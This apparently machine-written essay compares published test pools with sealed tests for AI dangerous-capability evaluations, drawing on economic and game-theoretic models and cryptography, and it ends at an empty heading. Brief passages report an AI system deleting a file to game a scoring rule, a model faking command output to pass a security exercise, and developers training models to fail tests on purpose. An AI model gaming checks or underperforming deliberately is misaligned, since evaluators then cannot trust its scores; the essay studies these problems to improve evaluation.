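# Disclosed item pools versus sealed tests in evaluating AI dangerous capabilities

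## What are disclosed item pools and sealed tests?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. The evaluator is the body that writes, runs or scores the test, and the developer is the organisation that trains the model. Before testing, the evaluator must decide how much of the test the developer may see. It can publish its questions as a disclosed item pool, which anyone can read, or it can run a sealed test, withholding the questions from developers until test day and often afterwards.

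An invented and harmless example shows the range of choices. An evaluator wants to measure how well a model finds security mistakes in ordinary web programs. It writes 600 short programs, plants one mistake in each, and hides a word that only someone who exploits the mistake can read. On test day the model faces 60 programs and scores a point for every hidden word it submits. The evaluator could run this test in four ways:

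- It publishes all 600 programs months ahead, with the hidden words and the scoring rule, and takes the 60 from them.
- It publishes only a description of what the test covers, naming six kinds of mistake and a maximum program length. On the day, a computer picks 60 of the unpublished programs at random or generates 60 new ones.
- It publishes the same description, but it has chosen the 60 programs long before and keeps them locked away. Every model faces the same 60.
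- It publishes nothing except that a security test will take place.

Each program, together with its rule for awarding the point, is an item. The 600 programs are the item pool, the finite stock of written items from which the evaluator draws a test. The test domain is the full range of knowledge or tasks that the test should represent. In this example, it is every security mistake that ordinary web programs contain, which is far more than 600 programs or six kinds of mistake could cover. Run-time sampling means choosing or generating the items at random on the day of the test. An evaluator that has published all 600 items can still draw the 60 at the last moment. The developer has then read every item but doesn't know which ones will count.

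*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing the dangerous capabilities of language models, includes a pool of four-choice questions, each with an estimated difficulty. When evaluators rotate questions in and out of the pool, they keep a fixed "anchor" subset to try to keep old and new scores on the same scale.

The idea of a domain comes from psychometrics, the science of testing people. *Measuring Up* (Koretz, 2011) explains it with a vocabulary test, for which an examiner picks words that some applicants will know and others will not. *Why We Should Care About Test Score Inflation* (Eduwonkette, 2008) retells a version in which 40 words represent a vocabulary of about 11,000. The examiner wants to estimate how many of the 11,000 the applicant knows, and the score is useful only as long as the 40 remain a fair sample.

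### What the evaluations are for

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes dangerous capability evaluations as checks for particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to aid in cyberattacks. In a statement of its approach, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024) listed several forms: automated question sets; tasks for AI agents that act semi-autonomously; "human uplift" studies, which compare what people can do with a model and with existing tools such as web search; and red-teaming, in which experts probe a model and try to break its safeguards. The choice between a disclosed pool and a sealed test matters most for question sets and agent tasks, because red-teamers improvise and there is much less to publish or seal.

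Developers run many of these tests on their own models. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also design and run tests, as do specialist organisations such as SecureBio in biology and Pattern Labs in computer security. An outside evaluator does not necessarily have any power over whether a model is released. The British institute said in a 2024 statement that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. It also said that it kept details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed".

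Companies and governments still rely partly on these scores to make highly consequential decisions about releasing models, Bengio and colleagues report. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, through testing before release, that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. A few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

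Evaluators usually need a threshold to turn a score into a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper by practitioners at Pattern Labs, advises evaluators to start with the decision, identify the threats relevant to it and the capabilities those threats require, and then set the level at which a capability becomes dangerous. It recommends that all parties agree on that level before testing, because a dispute over the threshold does far more damage once the results are in. In the invented example, the evaluator might announce that a model which solves 40 of the 60 programs needs stronger safeguards. A test that misses a dangerous capability lets a harmful model through, while one that is too strict holds back a useful model and loses credibility.

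Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, observe that a model which answers 60% of a standardised set of security questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but that real attackers do not draw their tasks from a standardised set. They argue that evaluations give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because success proves that the model can do a task, while failure may mean only that the testers did not find the right way to bring the ability out. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark, and 71% on a single attempt once other researchers had given it better supporting software. Even the lower bound holds only if the model worked out the answer. Success proves very little if the model had memorised the answer, so it matters who has read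 the items.

### What an evaluator can disclose

"Publishing a test" can mean publishing the domain and the reasons for choosing it, the items, or the answers and the scoring rule. An evaluator can release any of these without the others.

Without a detailed description of what a test covers, outside readers can learn little from its scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) cites a private 33-question test in the report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The report describes the test as covering biological weapons and specific steps in making them, but readers cannot tell from this whether the questions require looking up facts or fine technical judgement, so they do not know what a high score would imply. The paper recommends publishing one sample question with its answer, which reveals almost nothing of the pool.

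Evaluators can also release items without their answers. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) puts such tests in a separate category, between fully public and private datasets, and describes their purpose as preventing direct training on the answers. The protection is partial, since in the invented example a developer with the 600 programs but not the hidden words could pay security experts to find the words.

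The scoring rule can have faults too, so it deserves as much attention as the items. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that awarded points for output identical to the contents of a certain file. The AI system deleted the file, submitted an empty answer, and earned a nearly perfect score. An outsider who could read the rule might have caught the loophole before the test, but a developer looking for an easy way to get the score it wanted might have found it too.

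### Item-level and domain-level gaming

Suppose the model in the example solves 30 of 60 programs. The developer then trains it on all 600 published programs with their hidden words, and it solves 60 of 60 on the next draw. It solves only 35 of 60 fresh programs from the same domain. Of the 30 points gained, 5 carry over to fresh items and 25 are score inflation, the part of a gain that does not carry over. Changing a score by training on particular items, without a matching change in the underlying ability, is called item-level gaming. Here it pushes the score past the threshold of 40, which the model would not have reached on fresh programs. A developer may well prefer a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and it could train the model to fail the 600 published programs in the same way.

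A similar distortion can arise without anyone intending it, because developers train models on vast collections of web text that can include published tests. Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in the training data, however they got there. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that had to extract hidden text from a file in a security exercise. The model wrote out a command and its correct output without ever accessing the file, then submitted the hidden text and passed.

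Domain-level gaming does not require seeing any test items. The developer reads only the public description, which lists six kinds of mistake and limits program length. It trains the model on thousands of its own programs that fit the description and drops its other security work. The model now solves 55 of the 60 items, and would solve about 55 of any other 60 that fit the description, because it has learnt to find those six kinds of mistake in short programs. It is no better than before at finding a seventh kind, or a mistake spread over 50,000 lines of code. Anyone who reads the score as a measure of skill with web programs in general is misled. Fresh items would reveal the error only if they came from parts of the domain that the description leaves out.

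Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a school test to the curriculum does not by itself prevent score inflation, since teachers can still neglect whatever the test omits. In a 2008 interview with Education Week, he said that inflation requires the people preparing for a test to know something about its content, format, style or scoring in advance. They can usually learn that from earlier tests, without seeing the live questions.

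*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI models. It sorts contamination by the remedy that each kind defeats, and finds that a private test set only keeps the items themselves out of the training data. A model can still train on the documents from which the items were written, or on the general pattern that the items follow. Models that do well on newly written word problems often fail when someone renames the characters or changes the numbers, even though no item has leaked. For this problem, the paper proposes choosing a set of harmless alterations before scoring and reporting results on the original and altered items side by side. A gap larger than chance is then evidence, though not proof, that the model has learnt the pattern instead of the skill. The paper's categories are hard to apply consistently. When two outside coders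 applied them to published evaluation documents, their median agreement was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Sampling items at run time from an unpublished pool and sealing a test both defend against item-level gaming. Neither does much against domain-level gaming if the evaluator has announced a narrow domain.

### The dispute

One argument for disclosure is that a published test shows developers which abilities the evaluator considers dangerous, so they know where to direct their work. Another is that outsiders can find mistakes in the test. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set. Because anyone could read the problems, other researchers were able to clean up the faulty ones, and on the corrected set Llama made eight times as many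 errors as Claude.

Sealed tests also have faults, and fewer people can see them. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI keeps largely hidden. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) recounts that Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation until after OpenAI had announced its own result on it, and that an internal review later found errors in some of the questions. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues more generally that private tests reduce contamination but leave the curator in sole control of access, updates and scoring.

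Against disclosure stands the fact that developers can train on whatever they can read. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write the cost as a formula for how well an item separates strong models from weak ones:

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c the ability of the best current models. The function φ peaks where the two are equal, because an item that every model solves, or that none does, can't distinguish between models. The term z runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become through leaks or targeted training. At z = 1 the item carries no information, however well written it is. In the model, publishing live items raises z, while publishing the procedures (who writes the items, how the evaluator checks for contamination, when it retires old items) makes the evaluator more accountable and the test better. The paper concludes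 that evaluators should protect the items and open the procedures, but the model assumes both effects and the paper does not measure either one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), which advocates openness, proposes safeguards against contamination but concedes that their effectiveness in practice remains to be established.

Few people in this dispute want everything disclosed or everything sealed. Cruz and Aji propose an examination with public rules, budgets and scoring, in which developers hand in a frozen model before anyone outside the organising committee sees the tasks, and the organisers publish everything afterwards. They would hide even the types of task, to prevent domain-level gaming, in which developers build for the types they know will be tested. In a test of dangerous capabilities, however, this means that developers do not learn which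 dangers they should have been working on until the results are out.

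## How does announcing a test change what developers train for?

When an evaluator announces what it will test, developers have more reason to work on those things and less reason to work on anything else. Whether this does more good than harm depends on what developers would have done if they had to guess what would be tested. Economists have studied the same choice for school exams, pay schemes and bank regulation, and computer scientists have recently studied it for AI. Their models all assume that whoever takes the test wants to do well, which is not always true in tests of dangerous capabilities. The models best fit a developer that has to show it can prevent misuse, because there are many kinds of misuse, guarding against each one costs money, and the evaluator can check only some of them.

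### Announcing the topics

The simplest model comes from *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004 working paper; journal version 2006), which considers a city with too few police officers to watch every mile of road. If the city keeps their positions secret, drivers weigh the fine against a small chance of meeting an officer and may decide to speed everywhere. If it announces the positions, drivers slow down on the watched miles and speed on the rest. Secrecy works better when the police force is large, because the risk of being caught is high enough to slow drivers down everywhere. When the force is small, announcing works better because drivers at least obey the limit on the watched miles.

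In the school version, a syllabus has n topics and the examiner asks about m of them. A student who can't answer a question pays a penalty K, for instance a worse chance of getting into a good college. Learning a topic costs the student V. If the examiner keeps the questions secret, each topic comes up with probability m/n, so the student learns it only if

V < (m/n)K

All n topics take the same effort to learn and are equally likely to be among the m tested, so a student who doesn't know the questions in advance learns either every topic or none. The student learns them all if V, the effort of learning one topic, is below (m/n)K, where K is the benefit of knowing a topic that is tested. If the examiner announces the questions, the student learns only the m tested topics, and does so as long as V is below K. Announcing therefore produces more learning when V lies between (m/n)K and K.

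Suppose a test has 50 questions, each on a different topic from a list of 1,000, and a student is penalized 10 points for each topic tested but not learned. If the test is secret, the expected penalty for skipping a topic is 50/1,000 × 10 = 0.5. A student whose effort to learn a topic is 0.4 on the same scale therefore learns all 1,000, while a student whose effort is 0.6 learns none. If the test is announced, both learn exactly the 50 topics on it. The announcement reduces the first student's learning by 950 topics and increases the second's by 50, so it increases total learning only if the class has more than 19 students of the second type for every one of the first.

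The announcement also changes what the scores mean. When the questions are secret, one student gets 50 out of 50 and the other gets 0, and both scores are accurate. After an announcement, both get 50 out of 50 while knowing 5% of the syllabus. Lazear is mainly interested in how much students learn, so this loss of accuracy doesn't weigh heavily against announcing in his analysis. It matters much more to an evaluator using the score to decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

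As a middle way, the examiner can declare part of the syllabus eligible and draw the questions from it at random, which raises the chance that any one eligible topic comes up. For the student who learns a topic only if the expected penalty for skipping it exceeds 0.6, the examiner's best choice is to name 833 topics. The expected penalty on each is then 10 × 50/833, or just over 0.6, and the student learns all 833. If the examiner names 834, the expected penalty drops just below 0.6 and the student learns nothing. A disclosed pool with run-time sampling works in the same way, if its items really represent topics. In practice the threshold varies, so learning would fall off gradually as the examiner named more topics, but the examiner would still need a rough idea of how much effort learning takes.

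Lazear then lets the cost differ between students and between topics. His numerical example has 100 topics, 10 questions, a penalty of 0.5 and costs ranging from 0 to 1. When most costs are high, his assumptions imply that a student learns an average of 2.5 topics under an announced test and 0.25 under a secret one. When most are low, the averages are 7.5 under an announced test and 9.75 under a secret one. He thinks this explains why young children get a list of the ten words in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may hear only the general subject of their examination.

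For AI, Lazear's argument supports announcing topics, such as six kinds of security mistake, but not publishing items that a model can memorise. A child who learns the ten words knows ten more words, whereas a developer that trains its model on 600 published programs with their hidden words may have taught it only the hidden words. Lazear also assumes that learning one topic doesn't make the next one easier, and admits that this is unrealistic, since calculus is easier after algebra. If safeguards against one kind of misuse also help against others, an announced test would do more good than his formula suggests.

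### Hiding the weights

Even an evaluator that can test everything may have a reason not to disclose what the test will cover. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service should not know which part of the field their exam would cover, because they would then have to prepare for all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, work out when his argument holds, given that people dislike uncertainty and may need compensation for it.

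In their model, an employee has two tasks and the employer wants both done. One task is a little easier for the employee, and only he knows which. If task 1 is the easier one, his cost of effort is

c = ½(e₁ + λe₂)²

where e₁ and e₂ are his efforts on the two tasks and λ, which is at least 1, measures how much harder task 2 is for him. The employer cares most about whichever task gets less effort. It sees a noisy measure of performance on each task and pays a fixed rate for each.

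If the employer publishes equal rates, the employee spends all his time on the easier task. Paying more for the harder task would correct this, but the employer doesn't know which task that is. Offering a choice of two contracts, each with a higher rate for a different task, doesn't help, because the employee picks the one that pays more for his easier task and does only that task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published contracts of this simple kind can get both types of employee to work on both tasks.

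Under the opaque alternative, the employer announces that it will pay a high rate for one task and a low rate for the other, and that a coin toss will decide which task gets the high rate after the work is done. Suppose the employee has ten hours, and the employer will pay 1 for each hour spent on the chosen task and nothing for the other. He earns either 10 or 0 if he spends all ten hours on one task, and 5 for certain if he splits them evenly. The average is the same, so an employee who dislikes risk will split his time, while one who doesn't mind risk will stay with the easier task because it takes a little less effort.

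So the scheme depends on the employee's attitude to risk. It also fails if he has no private information about which task is easier, since the employer can then set suitable rates openly, or if the employer has little need for balanced work. Even when it succeeds it has a cost, because the employee bears more risk for the same total effort and will want more pay. Ederer and colleagues show that hiding the weights beats every published scheme in their class in three situations:

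- The employee only slightly prefers one task.
- He strongly dislikes risk, and the errors in measuring his performance are small.
- The measurement errors are small or highly correlated between the tasks, so that rewarding both tasks does little to even out bad luck.

They compare only pay schemes that are linear in measured performance. A more complicated published contract could do better than the coin toss, but they argue that such contracts are hard to describe and hard for employees to understand. This defence is weaker for an evaluator than for an employer, because an evaluator can publish a simple rule that a developer must pass in every area, which rewards balance without hiding anything. However, the rule doesn't help with areas the evaluator doesn't test.

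Nobody has shown how risk-averse AI developers are. A small company whose survival depends on one release may behave like the cautious employee. A large one with several releases a year could accept an occasional bad result and keep preparing for whatever takes the fewest resources.

### When fear of failing does harm

In the examples so far, frightened students and employees either did more of what the examiner wanted or gave up. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) studies a case in which fear also stops people from doing useful things. Bank regulators run stress tests to estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical crisis, and they must decide whether to show banks the models behind those estimates.

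In the 2020 working paper, Leitner and Williams give the bank a choice between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only a rough estimate of that value from its own model and passes the bank if the estimate exceeds a pass mark. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society is better off with it only if the asset would hold enough of its value in a crisis.

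If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough to pass, even when it knows that the estimate is wrong and the asset is bad. This is gaming, and it means that the bank's better information goes to waste. If the regulator keeps the estimate secret, the bank has to judge its own chance of passing, p. Write u for its gain if it passes and c for the cost of failing. It buys the risky asset only if

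p·u ≥ (1 − p)·c

If the bank gains 1 when an asset passes and loses 3 when it fails, it needs at least a 75% chance of passing to choose that asset. Bad assets are less likely to pass, so secrecy deters the bank from choosing many of them. But the bank will also turn down a good asset with a 70% chance, and society loses the benefit. An AI developer might similarly drop a useful biology tool with adequate safeguards because it can't tell whether the tool would fail a sealed test.

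The regulator can reduce a bank's fear of failing by making the test easier. Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, complete secrecy is better than complete disclosure. A lower mark reassures a bank with a good asset, while a bank with a bad one still has more reason to worry.

Partial disclosure can be better still. The regulator picks a cutoff above the pass mark and tells the bank only whether the regulator's estimate is above or below it. A bank told "below" may pass or fail, and it becomes more careful than it would with no information. A bank told "above" knows it will pass and games the test. The regulator accepts some gaming in the second case in return for more care in the first. According to Leitner and Williams's published abstract, some disclosure may be best if, for example, banks have a high appetite for risk or capital shortfalls are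 not very costly. If a bank is eager for risk, complete secrecy works only when the test is so hard that many good assets fail it.

All of this assumes that the regulator can adjust the test to suit the bank. In the working paper, Leitner and Williams also consider a regulator that must use one pass mark for banks that are very different from one another. Here the result reverses, and full transparency is better than secrecy. That seems to me the more realistic case for AI evaluations, where

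 a single threshold may have to serve both a start-up and one of the largest companies in the world.

The regulator also needs the power to carry out its threat to fail banks. Under the best secret policy, it sometimes fails a bank even when it estimates that the investment is worth allowing, because banks would become careless if they expected leniency. An evaluator with no say over releases, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can't make that threat by itself.

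### A game between an evaluator and a developer

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning directly to AI. The paper has a footer from NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but its acceptance there is unconfirmed.

In the game, F is the finite set of all tasks that matter to society. Each task f has a weight μ(f), which reflects how often people encounter it, and society wants the model with the best weighted average performance. The evaluator knows only some of these tasks. The developer also knows some, possibly including ones the evaluator has never thought of. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then picks a model, and the evaluator runs the test.

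If an evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer picks whichever model does best on it. The developer has no reason to build a different model that would do better on a very important task missing from the list. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed list that leaves something out, there is some set of missing tasks and weights for which the developer's choice is not the best one for society. This is a worst-case result, so a published list could still be a fair sample of what matters, and training for it could improve the model at everything else.

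Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret and draws one task from it at random. The developer's best response is to maximise its average score over the tasks that it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks they are. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is then at most

4B · TV(μ, π̃)

B is the largest possible difference between two models on any task, and π̃ is the developer's belief about which tasks will come up. TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 when the belief matches society's weights to 1 when the two don't overlap. If society cares equally about short web programs and large systems, and the developer expects them with probabilities of 60% and 40%, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. If the developer expects 75% and 25%, the distance is 0.25 and the bound is B. The loss can never exceed B, because it is an average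 of differences that are each at most B, so the bound adds no information once the distance reaches 0.25.

What a developer trains for depends on what it believes the evaluator can test, not on what the sealed test contains. A developer that overestimates the evaluator will prepare for tasks the evaluator could never have set. But if the developer correctly guesses that the evaluator knows about only six kinds of mistake, sealing the items gives the developer no reason to work on a seventh. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) adds a practical reason to doubt the effect of sealing, which is that developers may train on tasks that closely resemble the test items even when those items are held back.

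The bluff also wears off. One random task gives a very noisy score, so a real evaluator will want to use more, and in the repeated version of the game the developer sees them afterwards. If the evaluator uses k tasks in each round, the bound after t rounds is

4B · kt/(kt + |F|)

where |F| is the number of tasks in the full set. The fraction is the weight that the developer gives to the kt tasks it has seen, if its original belief counts for as much as |F| observations. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows every task in F, and that its original belief matched society's weights perfectly.

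With 1,000 tasks and 50 in each round, the bound is 0.19B after one round, 0.52B after three and 0.92B after six. After seven it is 1.04B. The loss can never exceed B, so from then on the bound doesn't rule out even the largest possible loss. That doesn't mean developers will start gaming the test in the seventh round. In general, the bound passes B once the number of tasks the developer has seen exceeds a third of F's size. Truong and colleagues write that the loss itself approaches 4B over time, but that can't be right, because the maximum is B.

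Using fewer tasks in each round makes the guarantee last longer but the scores much less reliable. With five tasks, the guarantee lasts for 66 rounds instead of six. But if a model's results on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.4, the random error in its average score is about 0.06 with 50 tasks and 0.18 with five. With an error of 0.18, an evaluator would struggle to decide whether a model is above or below a threshold.

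The better remedy is to keep changing what the test covers. Truong and colleagues let the evaluator look for gaps, through incident reports and audits for example, and move a share ρ of its test towards them in every round. The developer is then learning about a test that is itself improving. They also derive a rule of thumb for the number of tasks to use:

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the task results. With 1,000 tasks, a σ of 0.4 and a tenth of the test changing each round, the rule gives about four tasks. I wouldn't

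 take that number literally, because the rule adds the variance of the score to society's loss as if the two were in the same units, and a different exchange rate between them would give a different answer.

To test the theory, Truong and colleagues built a simulation from the results of 48 AI models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice questions. They used a statistical model to reduce the questions to eight underlying skills, and gave the evaluator only questions that needed four of them. A simulated developer divided a fixed budget among the eight skills. When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer's model stayed well short of the best one for society. When the evaluator drew tasks at random, the model came close to the best if the developer knew about most of the skills and had enough data. Over 200 rounds, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never changed its test,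 but rose and then fell if the evaluator changed it.

Because the simulated developer follows the theory's own rules, the simulation checks that the mathematics works as expected but provides little evidence about real companies. Truong and colleagues also point out that real tests change slowly. HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### A simulated market

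*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of users over 40 rounds. Each company's AI has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities, and so is each user group's satisfaction, but with different weights. In some runs language models play the companies, the regulator and the funders, and in others those actors follow fixed rules. The paper shares three of its four authors with *Strategic Evaluation*, so the two are not independent.

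Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the users whose needs it most closely matches. They compared runs in which all 13 benchmarks were public with runs in which all were private. In the runs with language models, making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With fixed rules, it narrowed the gap on nine.

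This happens because the simulation models a private benchmark by giving the six abilities somewhat different weights from the public version. The difference in weights stands in for several things, including leaked items and training for a type of task. Suppose a model scores 0.8 for reasoning and 0.5 for knowledge. On a public medical benchmark that weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%, it gets 0.605. If the private version weights them equally, the same model gets 0.65, although it is no better at medicine and its users are no happier. Clinical reasoning went wrong in roughly this way, because the companies had invested more in reasoning than in knowledge.

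When Dave and colleagues made the benchmarks private but kept the weights the same, the pattern disappeared. For the runs with fixed rules, but not those with language models, they also separated the effect of the new scoring from the effect of any change in what the companies trained for. The scoring accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap, and they detected no effect on the companies' abilities on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. So the simulation provides almost no evidence that private tests make developers train differently, as *Strategic Evaluation* predicts they do.

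A simulation like this can show that an outcome is possible under stated assumptions, and researchers can change one assumption at a time to find out which produces it. It can also produce results that are hard to predict. When Dave and colleagues applied the private weights to the companies' starting abilities, they got the wrong direction for three benchmarks, so the companies' investments during the run mattered. But the simulation can't show how large the effect is in reality, or whether any real private benchmark has weights that differ in this way. Dave and colleagues describe their results as hypotheses to test, and they leave out the internal tests that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to deploy.

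### Where the models disagree

The models' conclusions differ largely because the test-taker has different options in each. Lazear's student can give up, which is sensible when the syllabus is long and any one question is unlikely to appear. Announcing what will be tested is then the only way to get the student to study. The developer in *Strategic Evaluation* always builds the model it expects to score best, so uncertainty about the test can only spread its effort more widely. Before using the game to argue for sealed tests, an evaluator therefore needs to know whether developers would really prepare for everything, or would decide that broad preparation takes too much effort and take their chances.

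The effect of announcing a test probably varies with the danger. A developer can run thousands of automated security tasks fairly cheaply, so a sealed test with a serious penalty might persuade it to check the full range of security skills. Studies of whether a model helps people with laboratory work need human participants and take far longer. A developer may skip these studies unless it knows that the evaluator will ask about that kind of help.

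Most of these models have only one student, employee, bank or developer, so they leave out competition, which could also matter. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) studies several developers who compete for a place in a ranking. Each has an AI model of unknown quality and can raise its score by training specifically for the benchmark.

The models also differ in who knows more. Ederer's employee knows which task is easier, and Leitner and Williams's bank knows what its asset is worth. Secrecy helps in those cases because it makes the better-informed party act on what it knows instead of on what the examiner will measure. The same goes for a developer that understands its AI model's dangers better than the evaluator does. But a government evaluator may know about threats that developers don't, and then secrecy hurts. In the game by Truong and colleagues, the developer prepares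 only for tasks it is aware of, however the evaluator selects them, so the evaluator has to tell it about the others.

The models also differ on whether effort aimed at the test has any value. Lazear counts every topic learned as a real gain, and Truong and colleagues assume that developers really improve at the tasks they train for. In Leitner and Williams's model, society gains nothing when a bank buys a bad asset that it knows will pass. Related research on strategic classification examines how people change their behaviour or their data to get a better decision from an algorithm. Truong and colleagues cite work in that field, including a 2020 paper by Braverman and Garg on randomness and noise, for the finding that the value of randomness depends on how much people game the system and how much they improve.

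It can be hard to tell gaming from real improvement even when the facts are public. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies on how much they disclose, and its scores rose sharply after the first edition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter from the group behind *Strategic Evaluation*, treats this as gaming, because companies had learned which indicators counted and disclosed accordingly. Lazear would presumably call it a success, since the companies disclosed things they had previously kept private. If they also became more open about subjects the index doesn't cover, the change was more than teaching to the test.

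## What must stay secret, and how large must a published pool be?

An evaluator that has decided which topics to announce still has to protect its test items. It can publish a pool of items and draw the test from it at random, so that only the draw has to stay secret. Cryptographers have long preferred small secrets of this kind, and their reasons also apply to tests unless a developer can train a model on the whole pool.

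### Small secrets

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. Two of them were that the system should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it, and that users should be able to change the keys easily. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) explains that cryptographers now expect a cipher to stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. It adds that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should have as few secrets as possible and make them easy to replace.

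*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a method. First, people can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. Second, if a computer picks the key at random, the designer can calculate how much work an attacker would need to guess it, whereas nobody can predict how hard a method will be to guess.

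In a test with a disclosed pool, the random draw serves as the key. The invented evaluator with 600 web programs needs only one long random number to choose 60 of them, because a published computer program turns that number into a list. If the number leaks the night before the test, the evaluator picks another. A fixed sealed test has a much larger secret, the 60 programs themselves. If they leak, security experts have to write 60 more and check that they are about as hard as the old ones, so that scores can be compared.

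Sealing can still be useful. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) accepts that hiding how a well-built system works may make it harder to attack, because attackers have to work that out first. Secrecy is dangerous when it is the only protection.

### Who gains from disclosure

Computer security experts like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. The legal scholar Peter Swire tried to reconcile them in a 2004 article. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. For a test, the attacker is a developer that wants a score its model hasn't earned, and the defenders are the evaluator and the outside researchers who might find faults. The parts of a test then come out differently:

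- Publishing the procedures for writing and retiring items helps defenders a good deal and attackers very little. Swire puts open-source software in this group.
- Publishing the draw before test day helps attackers and almost nobody else, like publishing the route of a troopship.
- Publishing the live items helps both, since researchers can correct them and developers can train on them.

Publishing some items could also help people who want to cause harm. A question about making a biological weapon could teach them something, unlike, probably, a puzzle about an invented web program. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites work by Shapiro and Siegel on disclosures that might aid terrorists. They found that the effect of a disclosure depends on how likely the attackers are to have the knowledge already, and on whether the government can use openness to find and fix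 weaknesses. An evaluator would have to consider both factors for each biology item before publishing it, even if the random draw from the pool worked well.

Secrecy works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn nothing from it or can't share what they learn. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the argument, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who gets past it can tell others where it is. A fixed sealed test gives developers many attempts, because they keep bringing new models, and *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that testing a model through its owner's interface shows the owner the questions in plain text. Swire suggests filling in some pits and digging others at random between attacks, so that each attack is like the first. Sampling questions at run time likewise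 makes each attempt at a test like the first.

Swire also argues that organisations without market competition, notably government agencies, tend to keep more secret than is good for society. Although this is a prediction from economic theory rather than a measurement, it is a reason to ask a government evaluator exactly what each secret protects.

### Why a huge number of draws gives little protection

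A developer that trains its model on every item in a published pool doesn't need to guess which ones the evaluator will draw. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to draw 50 items from a pool of 1,000, far too many for any computer to try, but an answer learnt for one draw works in every draw that includes the same item. A cipher is different, because an attacker who finds one key of a good cipher learns nothing about the others. A developer that trains its model on any 100 of the 1,000 items will have covered, on average, five of the 50 drawn, and one that trains on all 1,000 will have covered every possible draw.

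Memorising a published pool takes a person a lot of work. If the pool has 5,000 questions and a student needs ten minutes to memorise each answer, memorising them all takes over 800 hours, and learning the subject may be easier. Now suppose that each question and answer comes to 1,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. The whole pool would be 5 million tokens, or 0.0005% of a training collection of a trillion tokens.

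Even a very small model can memorise a public pool of 200 questions. *CoEval* (2026), a paper about generating tests automatically, trained a model with about half a billion parameters to memorise 200 public science questions. The model then answered all 200 correctly, but only 74% of 100 fresh questions. Before this training, it had scored 62.5% on the public questions and 53% on the fresh ones. Training therefore raised the public score by 37.5 points and the fresh score by 21, leaving about 16 points of score inflation. That figure is approximate because each fresh score has a sampling error of about 5 points.

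*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that larger models have a greater capacity for memorising text word for word. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately put test items into the training data. The gain in score grew with the size of the model and the number of times each item appeared.

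### What a score from a random draw measures

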